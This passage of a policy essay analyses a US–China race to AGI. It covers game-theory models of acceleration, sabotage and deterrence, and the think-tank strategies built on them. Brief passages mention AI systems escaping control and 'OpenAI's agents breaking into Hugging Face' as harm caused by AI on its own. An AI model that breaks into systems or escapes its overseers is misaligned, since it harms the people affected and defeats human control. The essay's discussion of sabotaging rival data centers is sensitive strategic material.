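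The advantage of acting early could also make a crisis more likely. A government that accepted the model would want to act while the gap was small, when it had the least evidence that the gap would grow. Sytsma recommends preparing options in advance and tracking how quickly AI spreads, how much the leader reinvests in hardware and how much its AI improves through use. Those measurements could help a government avoid overreacting, but only if it had them before it felt it had to decide.

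### What leads between companies can show

Leads between AI companies are the easiest to measure, and they have often been short. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI seemed far ahead of Google. *Situational Awareness* points out that Google was competing seriously about a year and a half later, and warns that China could catch up in the same way once its government decides to try.

A short delay can mean a large difference in ability. Because Anthropic's models now improve nearly twice as fast as before, a competitor six months behind would trail by about 14.5 points on the company's combined test score, compared with 7.5 at the earlier pace. On ARC-AGI-3, a company six months behind in September 2026 would have solved almost none of the puzzles, while the leader solved most of them. If progress keeps accelerating, the gap in ability could grow even if followers stay the same number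 of months behind.

Leads between companies are weak evidence about leads between countries. American companies hire each other's researchers, buy chips from the same suppliers and can study each other's products as soon as they go on sale. A government could make a national lead last longer by blocking chip exports, classifying research and keeping its best model secret. The top American company could also change every few months while the United States stayed ahead of China.

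A country's lead could also be shorter or less useful than a company's. Governments can put far more effort into spying than a company would dare to, and a country that felt threatened might sabotage its rival's data centers. Companies compete mainly for customers, so the best model often wins business immediately, while an army may need years to make good use of the same model.

Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each country can run. If China stole the model behind Mitre's million programmers but had only a fifth as much computing power to run it, both countries' models would get the same test scores, but the United States would have a million programmers and China would have 200,000.

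## Game-theory models of a race between two countries

Even a modest advantage from building AGI first could start a race, because a country that slows down for safety may lose that advantage to a rival that doesn't. RAND has published two attempts to model such a race with game theory. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when two countries would speed up at the expense of safety. Root examines when the United States and China would sabotage each other. Both start from the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND mathematicians invented in 1950.

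### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each spends a year in prison. If each betrays the other, both get five years. If only one betrays, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years.

Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Betrayal shortens the sentence from one year to nothing if the other stays silent, and from ten years to five if the other also betrays. So both betray and serve five years each, although they would have served only one if both had stayed silent. Neither can do better by changing only their own choice, which makes mutual betrayal a Nash equilibrium.

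An arms race can be a prisoner's dilemma. In an example from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, a country loses 1 point by building nuclear weapons but takes 2 from its rival if it alone builds them, for a net gain of 1. If both build, each loses 1 point, but each still prefers to build because it would lose 2 if only its rival built.

### How RAND's model works

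In Abraham and colleagues' basic model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them then develops AGI and receives a payoff of $A$. The other receives $B$, the payoff from adopting AGI that its rival built.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to $x$, which is less than 50 percent. If either accelerates, both also suffer a harm, $c$, from misuse, loss of control or war between great powers, even if the country that did not accelerate finishes first.

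If its rival stays at baseline, a country can expect $0.5A + 0.5B$ from doing the same. By accelerating it can expect $(1-x)A + xB - c$. Acceleration is better when

$(1-x)A + xB - c > 0.5A + 0.5B$,

which simplifies to

$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$.

The left side is the gain from accelerating, which equals the increase in the country's chance of being first times the extra value of being first.

If the rival accelerates, the country gets $xA + (1-x)B - c$ at baseline and $0.5A + 0.5B - c$ by accelerating too. The cost appears in both because the rival has already created the danger. It cancels, leaving

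$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > 0$,

which is true whenever being first is better than being second. So in this model a country that expects its rival to accelerate will always accelerate too, however large the risk. The size of $c$ affects only whether a country would be the one to break a mutual slowdown.

When the gain from accelerating exceeds $c$, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When $c$ is larger, they face a coordination game, in which each wants to match the other. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are then both Nash equilibria, although both countries prefer mutual caution.

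### An example with numbers

Let $A$ be 100, $B$ be 40 and $x$ be 0.3. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 12 points (0.2 × 60). The table shows its expected payoff when the harm from riskier AGI is 5 points and when it is 20.

| Country's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if c = 5 | Payoff if c = 20 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | Baseline | 70 | 70 |
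| Accelerate | Baseline | 77 | 62 |
| Baseline | Accelerate | 53 | 38 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 65 | 50 |

If accelerating has a cost of 5, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival stays at baseline (77 against 70) or accelerates (65 against 53). Both countries therefore accelerate and get 65 each, although each would get 70 if both stayed at baseline. With a cost of 20, a country does better by staying at baseline if its rival does (70 against 62).

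Raising $B$ or $x$ can also change the game, even if the danger doesn't increase. With the cost still at 5, raising $B$ to 80 reduces the gain from accelerating to 4, which is too little to justify breaking a slowdown. A promise to share AGI's benefits could have this effect if the other country believed it. Raising $x$ to 0.45 reduces the gain to 3, so making it harder to pull ahead also helps.

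The countries can race even when being first would not bring a decisive advantage. In this example, with a cost of 5, they would race if being first were worth 66 and being second 40. When RAND announced the study, however, it described each country as fearing that slowing down could give the other "a decisive edge".

Even when the danger is large enough to create a coordination game, the countries may not manage to cooperate. Abraham and colleagues call mutual caution as stable as mutual acceleration in this case, but that depends on how much each country trusts the other. If a country thinks its rival will stay at baseline with probability $q$, comparing the expected payoffs shows that it should do the same only when

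$q > \dfrac{(0.5 - x)(A - B)}{c}$.

With a cost of 20, a country has to be more than 60 percent sure that its rival won't race before it holds back too. With a cost of 13, just above the threshold for a coordination game, it has to be 92 percent sure, so a little suspicion would restart the race. With a cost of 100, it has to be only 12 percent sure.

This helps explain why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification, which lets each country show that it is keeping its promise. Verification can raise $q$, but it would not help in a game played once when the cost is 5, because a country would accelerate even if it were certain that its rival would not.

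### When the race lasts many rounds

Governments can change course before AGI arrives, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race in which the countries choose again each round. AGI does not arrive in a given round with probability $p$. Until it arrives, both countries benefit from ordinary progress in AI. Each earns $C$ per round if both stay at baseline and $D$ if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns $F$.

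If each country has to pick one pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when

$\dfrac{1-p}{p}\left[(0.5-x)(A-B) - c\right] < C - F$.

In the example with a cost of 5, the bracket equals 7. If $p$ is 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds to arrive on average, and the payoff per round has to be only about 0.8 higher for caution than for accelerating alone. If $p$ is 0.5, AGI takes two rounds on average, and the payoff has to be 7 higher. Abraham and colleagues therefore list a low chance of AGI in any round among the conditions that make cooperation easier.

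But a long wait helps only if caution has the higher payoff in the meantime. A country that accelerates alone might have better products to sell, which would make $F$ larger than $C$. Suppose it earns 1 more per round and the harm from riskier AGI is 20. Mutual caution is then stable if AGI is about two rounds away but not if it is about ten rounds away, because the extra profits add up over more rounds.

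Cooperation becomes easier if countries can respond to what the other has done. One strategy is the grim trigger, in which both stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Rearranging Abraham and colleagues' condition, cooperation is stable when

$c + \dfrac{p}{1-p}(C-D) > (1-p)(0.5-x)(A-B) + p(F-D)$.

The left side is what a country loses in the long term by ending cooperation, and the right side is the extra it gains by accelerating one round before its rival does. If $c = 5$, $C = 3$, $D = 2$ and $F = 4$, then at $p = 0.9$ the left side is 14 and the right side is 3, so both countries keep to the slowdown. At $p = 0.5$, the left side is 6 and the right side is 7, so each country has a reason to break it.

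The same two countries would race if they could choose only once, because neither could punish the other later. The threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer, since fewer rounds remain in which to carry it out. This is a reason to negotiate while AGI still seems distant, and it means that shorter forecasts could themselves undermine an agreement.

When AGI is very far off, the threat works only if both countries earn more at baseline than when both accelerate. Each country must also be able to detect that the other has broken the agreement, which is another reason for verification.

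For simplicity, the model assumes that the probability of AGI arriving in a given round is the same whatever the countries do, so accelerating changes who builds AGI but not when. Abraham and colleagues suggest letting this probability change as knowledge accumulates. If it also rose when countries accelerated, a race would leave less time for either side to reconsider.

### What the model takes for granted

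Abraham and colleagues describe their model as "mathematically neutral". The algebra is neutral, but several of the assumptions favor a race.

In the model, exactly one country develops AGI, which is defined as a discontinuous change from existing AI. These assumptions build in a prize for winning the race. If a rival could build its own AGI a few months later, $A$ might be only slightly larger than $B$, and most of the reason to race would disappear. The model can represent such a short lead only by changing the payoffs, because it doesn't include a second country that catches up.

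They also assume that both countries have the same payoffs and the same beliefs about risk. Suppose instead that the United States rates the harm from riskier AGI at 20 and China rates it at 5, and each knows the other's view. China accelerates regardless of what the United States does. The United States expects this and accelerates too, so one government's optimism is enough to make both race. The United States would also accelerate if it wrongly believed that China was optimistic.

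Giving both countries equal payoffs also assumes that China wants to be first as much as the United States does. If China cared mainly about using AI widely, it might value being first at 100 and being second at 90. With a cost of 5, it would prefer to stay at baseline as long as the United States did. But if the United States valued second place at only 40, it would accelerate, and China would follow. An observer who saw only that both countries were racing might not realize that only the United States had wanted to.

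Another assumption is that governments set the pace and companies follow. A company would keep much of the profit from being first but bear only a small part of the harm from a global disaster, so it could have reason to speed up when its government did not. Two governments that agreed to slow down would therefore need the power to make their companies comply.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and suggest ways to extend the model. It could include more than two players, give countries different payoffs, and let them act at different times or hide information from each other. It could also allow for the possibility that AGI never arrives, and separate the benefits of developing AGI from those of adopting it, which countries may pursue through different strategies.

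Some of the suggested changes would alter the result directly. If being second were better than being first, perhaps because the follower could copy AGI without paying to invent it, both countries would stay at baseline whatever the other did. Accelerating might also cause minor accidents that turned the public against AI and slowed the country's progress. That would raise $x$ and reduce the gain from racing.

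A larger advantage from being first may also make the race more dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival would have more reason to go to war to prevent it. They also expect such a race to increase the risk of losing control of the superintelligence and to undermine liberal democracy. If $A$ doubles to 200 in the earlier example, a country gains 32 by accelerating instead of 12, but if the cost also rose to 40 because of the larger advantage, mutual caution would become stable. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer to cooperate if each could rely on the other.

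### Whether one country's caution reduces the danger

Abraham and colleagues also note that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. Their finding that a country should always accelerate if its rival does would then fail, because $c$ would no longer cancel. In the earlier example, if a second accelerating country raised the cost by more than 12, caution would be the better response even to an accelerating rival.

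Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result by tying the danger to the country that wins. In their model a catastrophe can happen only if the winner raced. Making that change to the RAND example, so that both countries pay $c$ only if an accelerating country builds AGI first, gives three ranges:

- **Cost below about 17:** Both countries accelerate, as in the prisoner's dilemma.
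- **Cost between about 17 and 40:** Each country wants to do what the other does.
- **Cost above 40:** Both countries stay at baseline, even if they expect the other to accelerate.

A cautious country facing a racing rival still has a 30 percent chance of winning, and if it wins, it prevents the disaster. If the disaster is bad enough, that chance is worth more than the better position the country would gain by racing. In Abraham and colleagues' version, no disaster is bad enough to make caution the better choice, because the cautious country suffers the same harm whether it wins or loses.

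Which version is more realistic depends on the danger. A company that skipped safety tests is more likely to lose control of its AI, so it matters who wins. But a race could lead to war before anyone won, and then one side's caution would matter much less. Abraham and colleagues represent both dangers with a single number, $c$.

Roussel and colleagues ask when two governments would pause work on superintelligence. They assume that racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they infer from surveys of AI researchers. In their model of a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable countries, where a small advantage in capability matters a lot, both countries race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Both pause, whatever each expects the other to do, if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those thresholds, the result depends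 on whether each trusts the other to pause. If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

When one country is far ahead, it may pause without an agreement because its rival would probably lose even if it kept racing. The rival keeps racing because it has little chance of winning any other way. Roussel and colleagues call this scenario "Subversion".

They also claim that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive. Their model doesn't quite support this, because one of the two countries always wins, which leaves out the possibility that nobody can build superintelligence. The term they use for uncertainty instead measures how much luck affects the race, and more luck makes racing less useful.

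Roussel and colleagues think growing fear of losing control may have brought the conditions for a pause closer than people assume. Most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including open letters, opinion polls and the first international AI safety summits. It shows that officials took the subject more seriously, but not how they would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. Two of the seven coauthors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

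The forum post with the nuclear example also models a choice between building superintelligence and not building it. A mutual pause becomes stable once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 50 percent if doom is only as bad as winning is good.

That threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses if neither side builds AGI. In the RAND model, two cautious countries still build AGI and each has an even chance of coming second, so fear of second place remains a reason to accelerate. A complete halt could be more stable than a careful race in this respect, although fear of losing would still affect how much each side had to trust the other before it stopped.

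*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the size of the disaster has no effect on when a country would deploy AGI. The first country to get AGI dominates the other completely, so the loser cannot retaliate, and a country that waits does nothing to make a disaster less likely. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that holds back can keep the peace, and each side is more reluctant to strike first when war would be more destructive.

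These papers differ mainly on whether one country's caution makes everyone safer. The answer depends on facts that game theory can't establish: how AI systems fail, whether safety research spreads to other countries, and whether a careful developer that finished first could stop others from building something dangerous.

### Root's games of sabotage

In the models described so far, countries compete by developing AI faster. Root's models allow them to damage each other's programs. The first is a single-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but both countries choose sabotage.

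In a hypothetical example, two countries each gain 10 points of growth if they cooperate and 5 if they sabotage each other. If only one sabotages, it gains 12 and the other gains 2. Each country does better by sabotaging, whether the other cooperates (12 against 10) or sabotages (5 against 2). Both therefore sabotage and get half the growth they could have had, even though AGI itself has harmed neither.

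Root then adds wonder weapons, repetition and preemptive strikes. He finds that each makes the competition stronger and the situation less stable.

The stakes are higher if a country that damages its rival without being sabotaged itself can go on to build a "wonder weapon", one powerful enough to be decisive. In the invented example, that country's payoff might rise from 12 to 30, and its victim's might fall from 2 to −20. The 10 points from cooperating would then look small compared with the danger of being the only one to hold back.

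His finding on repetition seems to conflict with that of Abraham and colleagues, who find that repeated choices can support cooperation. The difference may depend on whether a country can retaliate after the other cheats. The grim trigger deters cheating because both countries remain able to punish it in later rounds. If one breakthrough left the victim unable to respond, the threat of punishment would do little to deter cheating, and each round would bring another chance of falling permanently behind.

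When preemptive strikes are possible, a country has a reason to attack if it fears its rival will succeed. Suppose a country would lose 20 points by striking, but would prevent a breakthrough by its rival that would lose it 100. Striking would leave it better off on average if it thought the breakthrough was otherwise more than 20 percent likely. The rival could make the same calculation, and might strike earlier because it expected to be attacked.

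*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr at RAND, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the calculation above, if resilience through better defenses reduced the harm from a rival's breakthrough from 100 to 40, the attacker would need to think the breakthrough more than 50 percent likely before a strike made sense. Assurance could lower the attacker's estimate of that likelihood.

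Root's last model adds shared risks that build up over time, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. He finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. The two countries might agree on this while still competing.

Shared risks could also make sabotage more attractive. A government that believed its rival was about to lose control of an AI system might see a cyberattack on the project as self-defense, especially if it doubted that the rival would keep an agreement. But the attack could also damage the system's safeguards, and a laboratory that lost several months of work might cut safety tests to catch up.

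## The strategies the think tanks recommend

Most results in the game-theory models depend on how much a country gains by building AGI first. Think tanks also recommend different strategies to the US government depending on how large they expect that gain to be. A government has reason to sprint for AGI, or to threaten any rival that does, if it expects the first country to dominate all others. If it expects the lead to be short or hard to use, it can spend more on getting through the transition safely.

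| Strategy | Main measure | When AGI arrives | What the first country gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the race | Several government crash programs | Very soon | Dominance that could last a century |
| Threaten sabotage | Attacks on any project that is about to win | At a moment rivals can recognize | Enough power to make war worth risking |
| Ride out the transition | Protection for American AI and answers to new enemy weapons | Unknown, perhaps gradually | Probably less than its rivals fear |
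| Prepare the government | Tests of AI models and plans for accidents | Unknown, but AI improves quickly | Left open |

### Winning the race

SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* is a six-page January 2025 memo to the president. SCSP wants the government to fund several "moonshot" programs at once, modeled on the Manhattan Project, so that one can succeed if others fail. It proposes a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region. A general would lead the project under the president's AI czar, much as a general helped run Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine program. SCSP also calls for a national infrastructure bank that would lend to AGI projects and invest in them.

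SCSP also asks the National Security Council for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that an enemy has turned against the United States. Its examples include systems that design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks on their own. For defense, it recommends mandatory cybersecurity standards for AGI developers and export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data.

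The memo gives little evidence for its timeline. SCSP told the U.S. president to expect the next level of AGI that year, citing an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an article by SCSP's own president. Because SCSP treats AGI as a series of levels, it is hard to say whether the prediction came true.

SCSP says the right measures could secure American dominance "for the next century" but doesn't explain why a lead would last that long. It compares AGI to electrification and digitization, which spread through whole economies over decades. If AGI resembles them, as Ding's work on industrial revolutions would suggest, training engineers and helping companies adopt AI may matter more than a cluster on a military base.

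SCSP says its programs are affordable because AGI depends on more than hardware, but it includes no budget. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, says Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were expected to spend up to $320 billion on AI in 2025 alone. A government program would be very expensive if it tried to compete with those companies, but it might not need to be a moonshot if it relied on them.

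If AGI is decades away, the programs could spend years on whichever methods looked best in 2025. If it comes soon and the lead is decisive, the strategy would be most useful but also most dangerous, because China would have a strong reason to attack. A single cluster on a known base would be an obvious target. SCSP discusses American attacks on foreign AGI in more detail than foreign attacks on American AGI.

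RAND's Frelinger and Mueller make a broader criticism, according to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique of their AGI Rideout paper. They argue that the case for a sprint relies on five assumptions:

- The United States gets to AGI first.
- The benefits arrive quickly.
- Rivals do not take dangerous preventive action.
- The lead becomes a lasting monopoly.
- Disruption at home stays manageable.

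If each assumption had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would hold only about a third of the time. A sprint could still be worthwhile if one of them failed. For example, if the lead turned out to be short, the United States would still have AGI but would have taken more risk than necessary to get it.

### Threatening sabotage

A government that believes AI could give one country a decisive lead, but doubts it would be that country, might prefer that no country gain one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds on this idea to describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a country makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage discourages anyone from trying.

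Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang ran the company Scale AI at the time. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded SCSP, which shares some of the proposal's aims. The proposal combines deterrence with efforts to keep the United States competitive and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying a data center. Hendrycks and colleagues think countries would do this because a rival may use a superintelligence against them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

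*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks this argument into separate claims, including that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, and that China would turn to sabotage to prevent this. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, explains that the advantage would have to be so large that even countries with nuclear weapons could offer little resistance. For deterrence to work, China would also need the means to sabotage the project, and the United States would have to believe that China would use them.

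RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr replied in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They argued, in Mazarr's later summary, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat of attack is not believable. Intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A country that thought it could finish its AI before its rival struck would also have a reason to hurry.

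The first objection is convincing for bombing but less so for cyberattacks, since an attacker might need to corrupt only one training run. Even then, the attacker would gain little besides time. If each successful attack set a project back two months, the attacker would have to succeed six times a year to stop all progress, and the defenders would fix some of their weaknesses after each attack.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers. They argue that intelligence agencies and military hackers need no new doctrine to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, because their mandate already covers both. They also reject RAND's description of the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", because they consider sabotage self-defense against a bid for dominance.

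They are probably right that countries will prepare for sabotage whatever think tanks recommend. But a government that also announces when it will attack puts itself under pressure to do so when its rival seems to have crossed the line, even if the evidence is poor.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also flawed. Mazarr points out that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first.

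*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions would push a state toward a preventive attack. In his newsletter, Import AI, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark summarizes the paper as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark sees a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. They can tell leaders how much AI might change the world, which could make an attack more tempting, or say little and hope that powerful AI turns out to be stabilizing.

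This dilemma is worst for supporters of MAIM, whose strategy works only if leaders believe superintelligence would be decisive. If that belief is wrong, two nuclear powers could go to war over an advantage that would have faded on its own.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller reject both the sprint and the threat of preventive attack. In their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States focuses on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI development unfolds, and on giving its leaders as many long-term options as possible.

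The nuclear precedent is the shift from vulnerable bombers, which pressured both sides to strike early, to submarines, underground silos and spare command posts that could survive an attack. Neither superpower had to win the arms race or stop building weapons to benefit from this shift.

AGI could create similar pressure in two ways. If China could cripple American AI with one attack, it might be tempted to do so when it feared that the United States was about to build AGI. If the United States had no defense against weapons that Chinese AI might produce, it might be tempted to attack first. Rideout includes measures for both.

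To deal with the first, Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient AI ecosystem, which includes data centers and the people, power supplies and chips that AI development depends on. *Analytical Evaluation Report* lists hardening, dispersal, backup capacity and protection for key staff among the measures. TechRadar reports that Iranian missile strikes on Amazon data centers in 2026 knocked some American military capabilities offline.

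Suppose an attacker has a 70 percent chance of disabling any one site. If the important work takes place at four sites instead of one, and each can continue alone, the chance of stopping it all falls from 70 percent to about 24 percent. This assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. If all four sites ran the same software, one flaw could let the attacker disable them together, so the backups also need to differ from one another.

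Resilience also has drawbacks. Keeping copies of a model in more places makes it easier to restore after an attack but gives spies more places to steal it from. Spare data centers are expensive, and strengthening old systems takes engineers away from building new ones. The anonymous critic doubts Frelinger and Mueller's claim that Rideout is relatively cheap, which seems reasonable for the larger measures. Others, such as storing backups offline or planning how to move staff during a crisis, cost much less.

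The United States would try to spot new weapons early and develop countermeasures. If China found a better way to track submarines, for example, the Navy might respond with decoys or new patrol routes. According to the critic, Frelinger and Mueller propose a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses and a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up the response. The Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office would help coordinate the work.

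Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a country can tell when its rival is close to AGI, but they expect the new center to notice dangerous uses of AI in time to counter them. The critic sees this as a contradiction. Their position is defensible for physical weapons, because a new submarine sensor needs sea trials and a factory to build it, while an AI model can improve without any visible change to its data center. The distinction is much weaker for cyber weapons, which also leave few traces before use.

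New agencies could also compete with existing ones for staff and authority, slowing the response they are supposed to speed up. Frelinger and Mueller would need to show why an expanded Pentagon office could not do the same job.

Frelinger and Mueller consider an all-out race to AGI a major danger in itself, so they don't recommend trying to win it. They don't recommend slowing it either, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. American companies could therefore still build AGI first under Rideout.

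But Rideout also leaves companies under much the same pressure to hurry. Backup systems and better cyber defenses could limit the damage if an AI system escaped, but they would do little to stop a company from cutting safety tests to keep up with a competitor.

China might also see resilience as a threat. During the Cold War, missile defenses alarmed the other side because they could shield a country that struck first from retaliation. Similarly, if China saw sabotage as its last defense against an American superintelligence, better-protected American data centers would take that defense away. Rideout would then make an attack less likely to succeed but could make China more anxious to act before the protections were complete.

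### If the first country's lead is decisive

The strongest objection to Rideout is that, if AGI can improve itself quickly, a country that survives its rival's breakthrough may only fall further behind. The anonymous critic argues that nuclear weapons stay much the same after a country builds them, whereas AGI could keep widening the gap. Countermeasures that take two years to develop would be useless against weapons that change every month.

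Even RAND has published work that supports part of this objection. The summary of an essay on RAND's *Research and Commentary* page warns that nuclear strategy had time to adapt but AGI strategy won't. The superpowers took more than a decade to shift away from vulnerable bombers. The United States and its rivals may have to deliberately build the freedom of action that was taken for granted in the nuclear era.

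In a paper on international security, OpenAI describes a future in which AI produces a century of military science every decade. The US Navy plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles. In this future, military science would be 50 years beyond what planners would have expected by the time the last submarine retired, before that submarine had even first deployed. If that science included a reliable way to find submarines, a president could no longer count on them to survive a first strike.

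That would be a serious problem for Rideout. However, the attacker would still need time to build and place the sensors, and the other side could use its own AI to hide its submarines. The objection is strongest if one country has a century of extra science and the other has almost none.

According to the critic, Frelinger and Mueller answer that the benefits of AGI may spread gradually, that organizations will take time to use it, and that fast followers may catch up. They do not claim to know this, but they argue that a strategy is too fragile to rely on if it requires both that AGI be decisive and that the United States win.

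Whether a sprint makes sense depends on how likely a lead is to be decisive and how much the sprint would raise the risk of war. Suppose, as an invented example, that a sprint would raise the chance that the United States gets AGI first from 70 to 80 percent, but would add 4 percentage points to the chance of war between great powers. If the war would be as bad as losing a decisive race, the sprint makes sense only if a lead is more than 40 percent likely to be decisive. If China also feared a decisive lead, the sprint might add 8 points to the chance of war, and the threshold would rise to 80 percent.

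This shows that supporters of a sprint have to establish both that a decisive lead is possible and that sprinting would improve the odds of winning by more than it increases other dangers. But it doesn't prove that Rideout is right, because someone could put the extra risk of war at 1 point, which would lower the threshold to 10 percent.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, depends more openly on change being gradual. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields much earlier than others, so that there is no single moment when one country could dominate. He thinks a series of separate dangers is more likely, including terrorist attacks that use AI and accidents in which AI systems cause harm on their own. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face roughly fits the second category.

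Like Rideout, his strategy makes resilience the priority. He adds that the United States should formally promise not to attack China's AI projects, a promise China could match, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. He also wants better intelligence on foreign AI programs and on risks such as loss of control.

The promise would be easy to break, and Mazarr acknowledges that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges alone to solve the problem. The promise may mainly serve to restrain the government that makes it, since officials planning an attack would have to argue against their own declared policy. Mazarr also concedes that his reasoning could change if a single, profound threshold appeared. The United States would then have reassured its rival just when it most wanted the option to strike.

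### Preparing the government

Egan and colleagues want the federal government to notice new AI risks, change policy quickly and respond well when something goes wrong. These measures don't depend on AGI, and most would be useful for AI systems that already exist. Egan and colleagues avoid the question of who would win.

Egan and colleagues begin with the problem that companies know far more about AI than the government does. By their figures, the United States has 74.4 percent of the world's computing power, and the private sector owns almost 94 percent of that, or about 70 percent of the world's total. They think the companies lack the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage the risks by themselves.

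They would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, the lead agency for AI risks and give it enough money to test advanced models. Congress would protect employees who report dangers. The White House science office would prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing, to use if voluntary cooperation proved inadequate. With the plan ready, the government could act quickly without imposing rules before it had evidence that they were needed.

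The science office and the National Security Council would jointly lead a working group that draws up other contingency plans and reports regularly to Congress. AI companies would help update the government's playbooks for cyber incidents and take part in exercises. There would also be a standing process for finding out what went wrong after a serious incident. METR did some of this work after the Hugging Face attack, but as a private nonprofit it could not make anyone follow its advice.

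Egan and colleagues argue against waiting for clear evidence because safeguards take time to develop. They also warn that an accident could turn the public against AI, just as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades. That risk gives people who mainly want faster progress a reason to support safety measures. CNAS (2024) had already urged the government to plan for AI disasters that begin abroad but affect the United States.

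The main weakness of Egan and colleagues' plan is that learning from incidents works only if the early ones are small enough to recover from. The plan would also do little if China gained a decisive lead, since better crisis management doesn't change which country is stronger. Still, being wrong about AGI would do less damage under this plan than under any of the others.

### Talking to China while preparing to steal from it

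Stokes's August 2026 CNAS report proposes a more competitive strategy. Its nine recommendations include balancing near-term and long-term investments in AI and ensuring that American technology does not help China's AI development. It also recommends that the United States offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy, without unnecessarily limiting their choices, and cushion the effects of AGI on society at home and abroad.

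Two of Stokes's recommendations seem to conflict. He wants the United States to discuss AGI with China through diplomatic channels, but also to prepare to reverse engineer or steal it if China gets it first. He argues that stealing it would be justified because China has taken American intellectual property. He acknowledges that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organized to collect technological secrets, so the preparations would have to start well in advance.

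Countries often spy on governments they negotiate with. In their 1972 arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union even promised not to interfere with the satellites they used to check each other's compliance. Preparing to steal AGI could also reduce the temptation to bomb it, because a government that expects to copy its rival's breakthrough within months has less reason to start a war to prevent it.

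But the two policies could undermine each other when the talks turn to details. Suppose American and Chinese officials wanted to discuss how to stop criminals from stealing dangerous models. Each side would need to describe how its laboratories protect their work, which would also help the other side's spies. The officials could still agree on a hotline or share warnings about terrorists without revealing much.

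Theft is also risky because a stolen system might not be safe to use. The thief could get the model without its testing records or access to the people who know its faults. If China had lost control of the system, or was about to, stealing it could bring the same problem to the United States.

Stokes's proposed exercise on intervening to stop China's AGI is harder to reconcile with diplomacy, because his options include bombing. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, said even talking about such attacks on civilian infrastructure was no different from terrorism. It cited Stokes's time in the White House and CNAS's ties to officials as reasons to think such ideas could become policy.

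The Global Times commentary shows a problem with having former officials write these strategies, because the experience that makes their advice credible in Washington can also make it look like a government plan to readers in Beijing. Global Times does not speak for the whole Chinese government, though, and it has its own reasons to make an American think tank look dangerous.

Stokes's recommendations are compatible with one another if Washington treats theft as a fallback, keeps military planning quiet and begins with narrow subjects. They conflict with the formal promise Mazarr recommends, never to attack China's AI projects, unless the exercise on intervention excluded attacks.

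### What supporters of every strategy could accept

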